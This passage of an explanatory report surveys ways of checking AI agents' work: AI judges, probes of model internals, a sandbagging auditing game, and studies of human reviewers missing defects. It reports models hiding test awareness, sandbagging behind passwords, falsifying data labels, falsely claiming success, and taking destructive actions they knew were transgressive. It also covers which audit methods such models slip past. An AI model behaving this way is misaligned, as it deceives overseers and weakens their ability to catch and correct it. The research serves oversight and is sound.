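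The figures for the strong agent imply that the judge using the recording passed about a quarter of the bad runs, while VAGEN passed about a ninth. Interaction accounts for only part of the improvement, since VAGEN could also look up any screenshot, while the other judge saw only the last 15. When the researchers took away VAGEN's access to the computer, its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 78.5 per cent, measured this time against the benchmark's own scripts, which contain some errors. Interaction therefore helps, but it takes more steps. VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps with access to the computer and 6.4 without it.

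This method has to start before the environment changes. A judge can inspect a finished spreadsheet, but it can't recover a deleted message that left no trace. In the kettle shop, the judge could catch the careless refund by checking the outgoing mail. It couldn't tell how the agent would treat an angry customer, because VAGEN verifies a result rather than testing the agent.

### Reading a model's internals

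The most common tool for examining a model's internals is the linear probe. At each layer of its network, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a direction in the space of those numbers that tends to separate one kind of input from another.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With a(x) for the activations at the last token of prompt x, and x⁺ and x⁻ for the two versions, the steps are:

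v = (1/16) × Σ [a(xᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ⁻)]

v̂ = v / ‖v‖

s(x) = a(x) · v̂

The first line averages the differences between the paired prompts, the second scales the result to length 1, and the third measures how far a new prompt lies in that direction. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (4, 5) for real users and (1, 1) for evaluators. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The average real-user prompt scores 6.4 and the average evaluator prompt scores 1.4. A new prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 2.0, so the probe places it close to the evaluator prompts. The arithmetic is the same for real models, which have thousands of activations per layer.

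In each of six openly available models, a probe at the best layer separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But the models seldom wrote about being in a test. An AI judge found no sign of it in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, and the probe scores barely predicted which answers would mention it. That result is hard to interpret because there were so few mentions to predict. The probe may also be partly detecting style, which differs between real chats and benchmark questions.

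Altering the activations is a stronger check. In four of the models, Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote, and the judge's score for evaluation awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction therefore affects what the models write about tests, rather than merely correlating with it. Li and colleagues cite similar experiments, including some in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which changing such directions also altered behaviour relevant to safety.

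Recent system cards include several cases where a model's internals and its written reasoning disagreed. Anthropic published a card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on it, internal readings suggested that the model suspected a test in about 29 per cent of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests. For individual turns, the readings and the text compared as follows:

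| Signs of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| In the internals only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

When the model's internals gave a clear sign of awareness of being tested, the model wrote about it in fewer than one turn in twenty, so someone reading only the text would have missed nearly all of these turns. But the internal reading also missed almost three-quarters of the turns in which the model openly wrote about a test. The two methods mostly detected different turns, so neither can be used as the standard for judging the other's accuracy.

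The disagreements extend beyond tests. When Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task, Anthropic's analysis of its internals indicated that the model was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a second-hand summary of the Claude Fable 5 card, reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24 per cent of training episodes in coding environments that were easy to exploit. This awareness apparently affected how the model presented its work but not the code itself.

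### A game with known answers

Disagreements like these are hard to resolve because nobody knows what the model was doing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute avoided this problem by building models whose secrets it already knew and asking a team of investigators to find them. Sandbagging means concealing an ability, for example by doing badly on a test of dangerous skills.

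A red team prepared five models, two of them sandbaggers. The sandbaggers performed poorly unless their input contained a hidden password, which let the organisers prove that these models were capable of better. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were benign. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team received the models and their test results without knowing which were the sandbaggers. It could also consult a small model that it knew to be benign.

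- Cedar, a sandbagger, imitated the small model's answers on many tests.
- Oak, also a sandbagger, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was the number of spaces that indented the list of tools.
- Baobab was benign but overused double negatives, as did Oak.
- Maple was benign but sometimes switched languages while reasoning.
- Yew was the small benign model with inactive layers added to make it look larger.

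In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and couldn't train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It correctly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three benign models and declared that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Only one of its five verdicts was right. In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared Maple but lost confidence about Oak, so two verdicts were right, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

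Including some that they tried only after the game, Taylor and colleagues assessed ten methods:

| Method | What the investigator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Reads the logs, partly with AI readers | Missed Cedar and raised false alarms |
| Prompting | Looks for surprising gains under new instructions | Unreliable, with false alarms |
| User persona attacks | Has the model write the prompts it expects to receive | Didn't separate sandbaggers from benign models |
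| Deception probes | Applies a linear probe for dishonest statements | Pointed to Cedar, but double negatives set it off |
| Sandbagging probes (after the game) | Applies a linear probe for deliberate underperformance | About as useful as deception probes |
| Fuzzing (after the game) | Adds noise to the internals and looks for better scores | Ambiguous |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Breaks the internals into many features and looks for suspicious ones | Some promise |
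| Training on the same test | Trains the model on one correct answer | Restored both sandbaggers, but also improved some benign models |
| Training on a different test | Does the same with another test's answer | Worked on Cedar but not on selective sandbagging |
| Anti-refusal training | Trains the model not to refuse requests | No effect on the sandbaggers |

Cedar is an example of agent B. It makes a weak model's mistakes in its transcripts because the red team trained it to copy one, and reading them didn't reveal its real ability. A single worked example was enough to bring that ability out. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, where it would have raised the score by about 35 points. But one example also raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 points, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything, and the method is better at removing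 sandbagging than at detecting it.

In the game, the red team trained the sandbagging in directly, so the models had no need to reason about it in writing. A model that planned its own deception might reveal it in its written reasoning and be easier to catch. But a password-locked ability may be easier to restore than one a model withholds for its own reasons. Five models and one blue team are also too few to estimate how often any method succeeds.

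Audits can do much better when the model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's usual methods on two benign models and three trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

### Is a re-test just another recording?

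A sceptic could argue that these methods have the same limit as recordings. A re-test produces another run, which a different agent could also match while behaving differently elsewhere. A reading of internals also comes from a particular input, so an agent that skips identity checks for angry customers may show nothing unusual while it deals with a polite one. The agent's parameters determine its behaviour on every input, but nobody can yet work out that behaviour from them.

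This rules out certainty, but some samples are far more informative than others. An evaluator comparing two explanations can look for a situation where they predict different actions, so that P(R | A) / P(R | B) is no longer 1. More levels with the coin at the far end wouldn't change the odds between an agent that seeks coins and one that only runs right, because both would act the same way. Suppose instead that the coin is moved, and the coin-seeking agent would collect it in 95 per cent of levels and the other in 55 per cent. If an agent collects ten out of ten, the odds that it seeks coins rise by a factor of about 240, since (0.95/0.55)¹⁰ ≈ 240.

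The evaluator has to think of the right situation to test, though, and real work often produces situations nobody thought of. Defenders of logs can therefore argue for recording agents in real use, where the conditions are the ones that matter and there is no test to detect. Incidents have changed developers' risk assessments before, as in 2026, when Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. But logs from real use come too late to inform a decision about release, and a rare failure may do its damage the first time anyone records it.

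A different objection applies to readings of a model's internals, which may be wrong in ways nobody can see. The auditing game supports this objection. The deception probes were right about Cedar, but the blue team had seen them fire on harmless double negatives and didn't trust them enough to act. When the team tested its probe on Oak by telling the model to underperform, the score didn't rise, and the team sensibly discarded the probe. So investigators can catch some bad probes, but a probe that passes this check may still fail on a model that sandbags for another reason. For now, a suspicious reading is better used to decide what to re-test. Changing the test conditions has a stronger track record, in cases from the moved coin to the single worked example.

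Access is the most practical obstacle. Anyone who can prompt a model can re-run it under new conditions, but they also need its activations to use probes and its parameters to train it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the exercise, notes that the promising methods require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Apollo couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning text, and METR's investigators couldn't re-run the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers can do this work themselves, but the public then depends on their account of the results. Taylor and colleagues have released their sandbagging models, so outsiders can at least practise on models known to sandbag.

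## How much human reviewers notice

A reviewer can miss a fault even when the record contains clear evidence of it. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, researchers had Claude read the full logs of 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, Claude found evidence of the agents' error that was logged before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent had acted on it. A human reviewer of the same logs would usually have had such evidence to find, but experiments with people suggest that they would often miss it, even if they could question the agent and test its work.

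### Code that looked fine

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In each task the agent wrote one function, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Two functions were correct. Two failed the automatic checks and came with a comment that pointed to the problem. The other two passed the checks but each contained a silent defect, an error in an agent's work that no visible check reveals. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

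In one task, the function had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds. The defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 per cent). In 34 of the other 43 cases (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The BASALT judges, by contrast, recorded their doubts by declaring a draw in up to 80 per cent of comparisons.

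Most participants who missed a defect had looked for one. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Furthest point reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in general ways, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
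| Fixed the defect | 28 |

More than half of the failures came from general checks. Some participants asked the agent to check its own code, which looks like verification but lets the agent decide what might be wrong.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Longer checking probably helped, but part of the difference may be the time they spent repairing the defect. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect (62 per cent, compared with 43 per cent), presumably because they were reading or thinking. So a manager who counted clicks and keystrokes would learn little about who was reviewing well. Eye movements and heart rate weren't reliable measures either.

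Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed.

A visible failure may have briefly made participants more alert. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the previous task had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The evidence for this effect is weak, because only six people contributed to the second figure and, across all the tasks, participants did about as well after seeing a visible failure (40 per cent) as before (39 per cent).

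These participants could run the code, edit it and ask the agent about it, none of which is possible with a replay or a log. People who had only a recording would have had fewer ways to find the same defects. On the other hand, the participants were trying to finish a task, and one said that the tasks "felt low stakes". A professional auditor might take more care.

The 39 per cent also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The function used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than".

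### Looking without seeing

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view while attending to something else. In the best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), 192 observers watched a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs and were asked to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked among the players for five seconds. Overall, 46 per cent of observers didn't notice.

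Observers missed the intruder more often when the counting task was harder. Of those who kept separate counts of bounced and thrown passes, 55 per cent missed it, compared with 36 per cent of those who kept a single count. Observers were also more likely to notice an intruder that resembled the team they were following. The black gorilla was seen by 58 per cent of those who watched the team in black, compared with 27 per cent of those who watched the team in white.

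Experts have this problem too. Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to a lung scan and asked radiologists to search the scan for nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The (Really Scary) Invisible Gorilla*, the picture was 48 times the size of a typical nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists missed it, although on average they scrolled past it more than four times. All of them saw it when shown the image again.

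A replay resembles the basketball video, since the viewer follows one part of a moving scene. A reviewer checking that the kettle shop's agent enters the right amount could easily overlook a change in another window. But the 83 per cent miss rate for gorillas doesn't predict how often reviewers will miss misconduct, because a gorilla has nothing to do with lung disease. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) found that professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. They interpret this as a sign of expertise, because the analysts had learned to filter out irrelevant information.

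The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* distinguishes irrelevant objects from unexpected findings that matter to the patient, such as a large breast mass on a scan taken for another reason. A forged identity check is more like the breast mass, because any refund reviewer who noticed it would care about it. It is harder to spot in one respect, because the strongest evidence in the careless run is an email that the agent never sent.

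### Long watches and rare faults

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours monitoring a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and reporting the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

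*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, describes a long dispute about what declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good from bad from their willingness to raise an alarm. Let H be the share of bad runs that a reviewer flags, and F the share of good runs that they flag by mistake. The ability, or sensitivity, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The judge in the earlier refund example flagged 70 per cent of bad runs and 5 per cent of good ones, so d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. Suppose that after an hour the judge flags only 55 per cent of bad runs. If false alarms have also fallen, to 2 per cent, d′ is still about 2.2, and the judge has simply become more reluctant to raise an alarm. If false alarms are still at 5 per cent, d′ has dropped to about 1.8, and the judge has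 become worse at telling the runs apart.

Asking for a suspicion score instead of a yes or no might correct for reviewers' reluctance to flag problems, but it wouldn't restore lost sensitivity. Early studies suggested that reluctance explains most of the decline in detection when events are infrequent, and that sensitivity suffers more when events come quickly. More recent work casts doubt on whether sensitivity falls at all, partly because tired observers may stop looking for a while.

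The decline probably applies most directly to someone who monitors an agent live or watches a replay at normal speed. Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice the double step on the dial, whereas someone reading a log can take a break or reread a page. Even so, a reader whose attention lapses partway through a long log won't know which pages to reread.

A more serious concern is that people often miss things that rarely appear. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites experiments by Wolfe and others in which untrained people searched images for targets that appeared 10 per cent of the time or less. They sometimes missed 40 per cent of the targets or more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92 per cent of items that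 appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of items that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Serious misbehaviour by agents can be about that rare. In the Apollo test described earlier, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. If people noticed falsified labels at the same rate as the players noticed the rarest items, they would catch about five of the 17. This is only an illustration, because judging a log involves reasoning as well as looking. Some of the laboratory misses were also probably hasty answers that the searchers would have corrected if allowed to, and people reading logs can usually correct theirs.

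But the habit of expecting to find nothing wrong should carry over to any kind of reviewing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third failed visibly, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Someone reviewing an agent that is nearly always right has much less reason to be suspicious and may well miss more defects than those participants did.

### Fifty hours for one log

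All these experiments assume that the reviewer at least looks at the relevant place, which is often impossible with long logs. At the 250 words a minute assumed earlier, a one-million-token log takes 50 hours to read. That is more than a working week, and Mackworth's observers began to flag after half an hour. That speed also suits ordinary prose. At 100 words a minute, which may be more realistic for code and error messages, the same log would take 125 hours.

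*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* left out seven logs of more than 200,000 characters because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". At four characters per token, 200,000 characters is only about 50,000 tokens, or two and a half hours of reading. The study also cites simulated vending businesses whose runs exceed 20 million tokens each, or about 1,000 hours of reading.

A reviewer with less time has to sample. Suppose a reviewer spends five hours on the million-token log and reads a random tenth of it. If the misconduct is visible in k separate places, the chance of reading at least one of them is

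1 − 0.9ᵏ

If a reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of reading any one place where misconduct appears in a recording, they have a 41 per cent chance of reading at least one of five such places. If they recognise the misconduct only half the time they read about it, their chance of noticing it in at least one of the five places falls to 23 per cent.

Reading only the end of a log isn't a good shortcut. In the 95 failed runs, the original error typically came about a fifth of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible result was two-thirds of the run. Searching for particular words is much faster if the reviewer knows what to search for. In the kettle shop, a reviewer could easily search for refunds issued without a verification email, but only after someone had thought of that way to cheat.

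### When trained reviewers agree

People can do much better than these experiments suggest when they have training, a clear question and a record of manageable length. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, studied how computer-using agents recover from their own mistakes. The tasks involved office documents and simulated websites for banking, travel and shopping, and runs averaged about 60 steps. Ten graduate students in AI read each run's instructions, actions and screenshots, and marked each rubric item as pass or fail. If a run failed, they also identified the step where it first went wrong and the type of error. They had to cite the steps that supported each label.

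For three of the agents, a second annotator independently labelled 30 per cent of the runs. The two annotators usually agreed on whether the agent had completed the whole task, with agreement rates of 89.2, 97.7 and 98.6 per cent for the three agents.

Agreement this high is encouraging, but these agents usually fail, which makes agreement easier. The agent with 98.6 per cent agreement, OpenCUA-72B, completes only 5.1 per cent of tasks. Two people who each passed 5.1 per cent of its runs at random would agree on about 90.3 per cent of them (0.051² + 0.949²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

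κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.986 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.86

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across the three agents, so the annotators were responding to the same things in the runs. When one annotator passed a run, the other also passed it roughly 85 to 89 per cent of the time. These figures cover only whether the agent completed the task, which is easier to judge than where it went wrong.

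Two evaluators can pass the same number of runs but disagree about which ones. In another check, Hu and colleagues compared human verdicts with an AI judge's on 245 runs. The humans and the judge each passed 29 runs, but only 22 of those were the same.

Reviewers can also agree because they have made the same mistake, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. The timetable defect in *Looks Fine to Me* is an extreme case. Eleven of the 12 participants left it in place, so two participants chosen at random would both have wrongly accepted the faulty code 83 per cent of the time (11/12 × 10/11).

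A shared rubric can produce the same effect. Hu and colleagues tell the judge to consider only the rubric item being scored and to accept any route to the required result. This makes sense for measuring task completion, but two annotators following such rules would both pass the careless kettle refund if the rubric covered only the voucher, the closed ticket and the "verified" mark.

### Helping reviewers notice more

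Telling reviewers to pay attention probably won't help much. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas breaks and feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Feedback may also have helped the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed them how their code had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They targeted their checks better but didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the gain, and participants may have become unusually suspicious. One said the results made them think there "might be a trap in the questions".

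With a good rubric, reviewers know what to check from the start. One that included trying a refund would have helped the participants who only reran the example. But reviewers working through a rubric, like viewers counting the basketball passes, may miss whatever it omits.

Asking reviewers at the end whether they noticed anything else unusual is unlikely to reveal what they missed. Simons and Chabris asked observers a similar question, then more specific ones, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella. Only one person who had missed the intruder in the first answer reported it in a later one. It would be better to have one reviewer apply the rubric and another watch the run without it. In an earlier version of the experiment, people who watched without counting always noticed the woman with the umbrella.

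Requiring reviewers to cite steps makes their accusations easy to check, as with AI readers, but a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has no step to cite. The form can solve this by asking for evidence that the agent met each requirement. If a reviewer had to cite the step where the kettle customer clicked the link, the careless run would fail, because it contains no such step. Citations don't prevent misreading, however. In five of the 35 cases where participants' targeted checks produced evidence of a silent defect, the participants didn't realise what the evidence meant.

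Evaluators can measure how much reviewers miss by planting runs with known faults among the real ones, as DeepMind did with its reference episodes. This method also works for written records. In *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), doctors interpreted four written radiology reports, one of which contained either a misplaced medical finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*. Comparing how often readers miss each kind of insertion helps distinguish failing to notice oddities from failing to notice what matters, and the same comparison would be useful for agents' logs.

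Planted faults also make bad runs less rare, which may help reviewers catch the real ones. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including pairing up searchers and slowing down their responses. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling searchers how they had done. It also increased false alarms, so a company using this method would need to allow time for second opinions.

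Evaluators can also use the catch rate on planted faults to estimate how many real ones reviewers missed. If reviewers flag 12 genuine bad runs and catch a share q of the planted ones, the estimated total number of genuine bad runs is 12/q. But this assumes that planted faults are as easy to spot as real ones. The estimate would be 16 if the planted faults were as obvious as the refund error, which nine of 12 participants fixed, and 144 if they were as subtle as the timetable error, which one in 12 fixed. Choosing realistic faults to plant is even harder if training on human approval has taught an agent to make mistakes that people overlook.

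## How much AI judges notice

AI judges don't get tired, and they cost far less than people. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) collected 850 recordings of people working at a computer, typically about 120 steps long. Human reviewers spent about three hours checking each recording, while GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released in April 2026, could judge one for about 40 cents. The shortage of human attention would matter much less if its verdicts were as good as a careful person's, but most AI judges tested so far pass too many bad runs, and the stricter ones tend to fail many good ones.

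### How an AI judge works

A developer first chooses what the judge will see. A full run usually contains too much, since every step of a web task can add a screenshot and pages of code. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write this choice as a function R that turns a run into the judge's input, p:

p = R(o₁, r₁, a₁, …, oₙ)

One tested design gives the judge the agent's reasoning text, its actions and the final page. Another gives the judge a second model's summary of how the pages changed. The judge can't notice anything left out of the material it is given.

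The developer also decides what form the judge's answer takes. Some judges give a plain pass or fail. Others rate the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass, or score it against a rubric item by item. The AgentHorizon judges also had to give a short reason, state their confidence and, if they marked a run as a fail, choose the type of mistake.

To validate a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels for the same runs. Two common measures are

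precision = good runs passed / all runs passed

recall = good runs passed / all good runs

The judge in the earlier refund example has a precision of 855/885, or about 97 per cent, although it passed 30 per cent of the bad runs. Its precision is high because the agent seldom broke the rules. If the agent had broken them half the time, the judge's precision would have been 76 per cent (475/625). So a judge's precision on one agent may not hold for another.

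### Judges that believed the agent

For AgentRewardBench, six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four web agents on tasks such as shopping, posting on a forum and updating workplace records. None of the 12 AI judges reached 70 per cent precision, so more than three in ten of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The most precise judge, which used GPT-4o, reached 69.8 per cent overall, with 94.6 per cent on simple workplace tasks and 63.0 per cent on tasks that required looking at pictures.

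The benchmarks' own rule-based checks were more precise, at 83.8 per cent, but they recognised only 55.9 per cent of the good runs. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and would reject a full sentence naming that park. On the WebArena tasks, the three methods gave these success rates:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rule-based check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
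| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge scored every agent too high, especially Qwen, which it overrated by 19 points. As a result, it ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The rule-based check did too, but the experts put GPT-4o well ahead.

Lù and colleagues reviewed the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and found four common types. Two came from relying on the agent's account. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this product was in the second row, and a judge without screenshots accepted this. In another run, the agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its explanation and passed the run.

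The other two types didn't depend on a false statement by the agent. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the cereal but never bought it. The judge wrongly concluded that it had, and passed the run. Another agent found the driving time that a user wanted but reported that the task was impossible. The judge saw the driving time on the screen and passed the run.

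Judges were even worse at spotting side effects, such as an unwanted purchase. When a judge using the smaller GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, the experts agreed only about 7 per cent of the time. More evidence didn't reliably help. When that judge reported success, the experts agreed 64.5 per cent of the time if it had seen the final screenshot and 62.1 per cent if it had also received a text description of the page's structure.

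### Near misses

These judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and some of the failures were obvious. AgentHorizon is a harder test of newer models. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings creates a bad run that is competent throughout but doesn't match its instruction. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it exactly as requested.

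After review, the benchmark had 523 good runs and 850 bad ones. Lù and colleagues tested judges in two ways. A direct judge received every step at once, with the screenshots shrunk to save space. An agentic judge could use tools to search the list of actions and open whichever screenshots it wanted at full size. These are some of the results on the hardest 528 runs:

| Judge | Good runs passed | Bad runs failed | Average of the two |
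|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, direct | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, with tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |

The last column shows balanced accuracy, which would be 50 per cent for a judge that passed everything. Tools helped GPT-5.5 a lot, made almost no difference to Gemini and made Qwen worse.

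One possible reason is that judges made little use of their freedom to open screenshots. Across the whole benchmark, GPT-5.5 opened about 12 screenshots per run and Qwen six. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, opened one on average, the minimum its instructions requested, and did slightly worse than chance on the hard runs. But Gemini opened about 30 per run and still scored lower than GPT-5.5, so opening more screenshots isn't enough. A judge that opens the right image also has to connect what it sees with a detail in the instruction. The comparison doesn't show which step goes wrong, because the software around the model changed along with its access to screenshots. That software can matter a lot. Qwen scored 71.6 per cent in one tool-using setup and 51.2 per cent in another.

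Judges with similar average accuracy can also make very different errors. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its runs and the judges make errors at the rates in the table. GPT-5.5 with tools would mark 41 per cent of the runs as successful, and Qwen judging directly would mark 66 per cent, although their balanced accuracies are only about three points apart. A company that wants to avoid releasing a careless agent would prefer GPT-5.5, the stricter judge, but it might mislead a developer who wants to know whether an agent can do a task at all.

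In a control experiment, the researchers withheld the instruction from Qwen and asked whether each run had succeeded. Qwen judged about 99 per cent of both the good and the bad runs successful. So the bad runs contained no general signs of failure, such as crashes or unfinished work, and a judge could catch them only by comparing the details with the instruction. With only the instruction and the last screenshot, Qwen's balanced accuracy was 49.1 per cent, no better than guessing. With the instruction and the list of actions but no screenshots, it was 57.7 per cent.

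Judges also had trouble with side effects. In one run, the person did the project-management work that the user wanted but also posted to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the run and GPT-5.5 failed it. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 failed the run and labelled it "bad side effect" in only 24.1 per cent of such cases. This figure understates how often it failed runs with side effects, because it often gave them the wrong label. Of the 301 bad runs among the hard runs, 107 involved side effects, and GPT-5.5 passed only about 30 of the 301. It must therefore have failed at least about 77 of the 107.

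The test is deliberately difficult, since the researchers chose hard runs that three other models often misjudged. On the easier runs, GPT-5.5 with tools scored 92.6 per cent. The test may also be too easy in one respect, because people made the recordings and the judges therefore had no reasoning text from an agent that could mislead them.

### A stricter judge

Some of these errors come from the judge's design. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called the Universal Verifier, which splits the work into many small steps. One model call writes a rubric from the task alone, before any call receives the run. In earlier versions, a single call wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to produce criteria that the agent had already met.

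The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. This avoids two common problems: looking only at the end of a run, and putting so many images into one request that the model misses the important one. The verifier scores the rubric twice, first using the agent's actions and text, then adding the screenshots. If the agent's claims conflict with the screenshots, the verifier relies on the screenshots. A separate step checks for side effects, which no rubric can list in advance. A run with 47 screenshots took about 65 model calls.

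The verifier produces two results. The outcome is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score measures how well the agent worked:

process score = points earned / points available

Only criteria that apply count towards the total. Suppose the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if organic are sold out. The rubric gives two points for finding the right page, four for buying organic and four for buying ordinary if organic are sold out. If organic blueberries are in stock and the agent buys them, the last criterion doesn't count, and the score is 6/6 instead of 6/10. An agent also shouldn't lose points twice for the same mistake. One agent had to find the net worth of the boy-band member with the longest surname, and chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. It lost points for that choice but not for looking up Timberlake's wealth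 correctly.

"Process" has a narrower meaning here than in the studies of corrupt success, where it included obeying the operator's policy. An agent blocked by a login page can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. In the kettle shop, if the verifier wrote its rubric from the customer's request alone, the rubric might omit the identity check.

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two earlier judges, called WebVoyager and WebJudge, on runs that people had labelled. The table gives the share of bad runs that each judge passed and of good runs that it failed, going by the human verdicts on outcome:

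| Judge | In-house set: bad runs passed | In-house set: good runs failed | Outside set: bad runs passed | Outside set: good runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager (GPT-5.2) | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The second row shows that a newer model alone doesn't account for the improvement. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager passed far fewer bad runs but failed more good ones.

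The verifier's false positive rate of 1 per cent on the in-house set of 140 runs is impressive, but the researchers tuned the verifier on that set. The 8 per cent rate on the outside set of 106 runs is probably a better guide. The verifier also marks almost a third of good runs as failures. This figure is very uncertain for the outside set, because the published rates imply that only about 17 of its runs were good.

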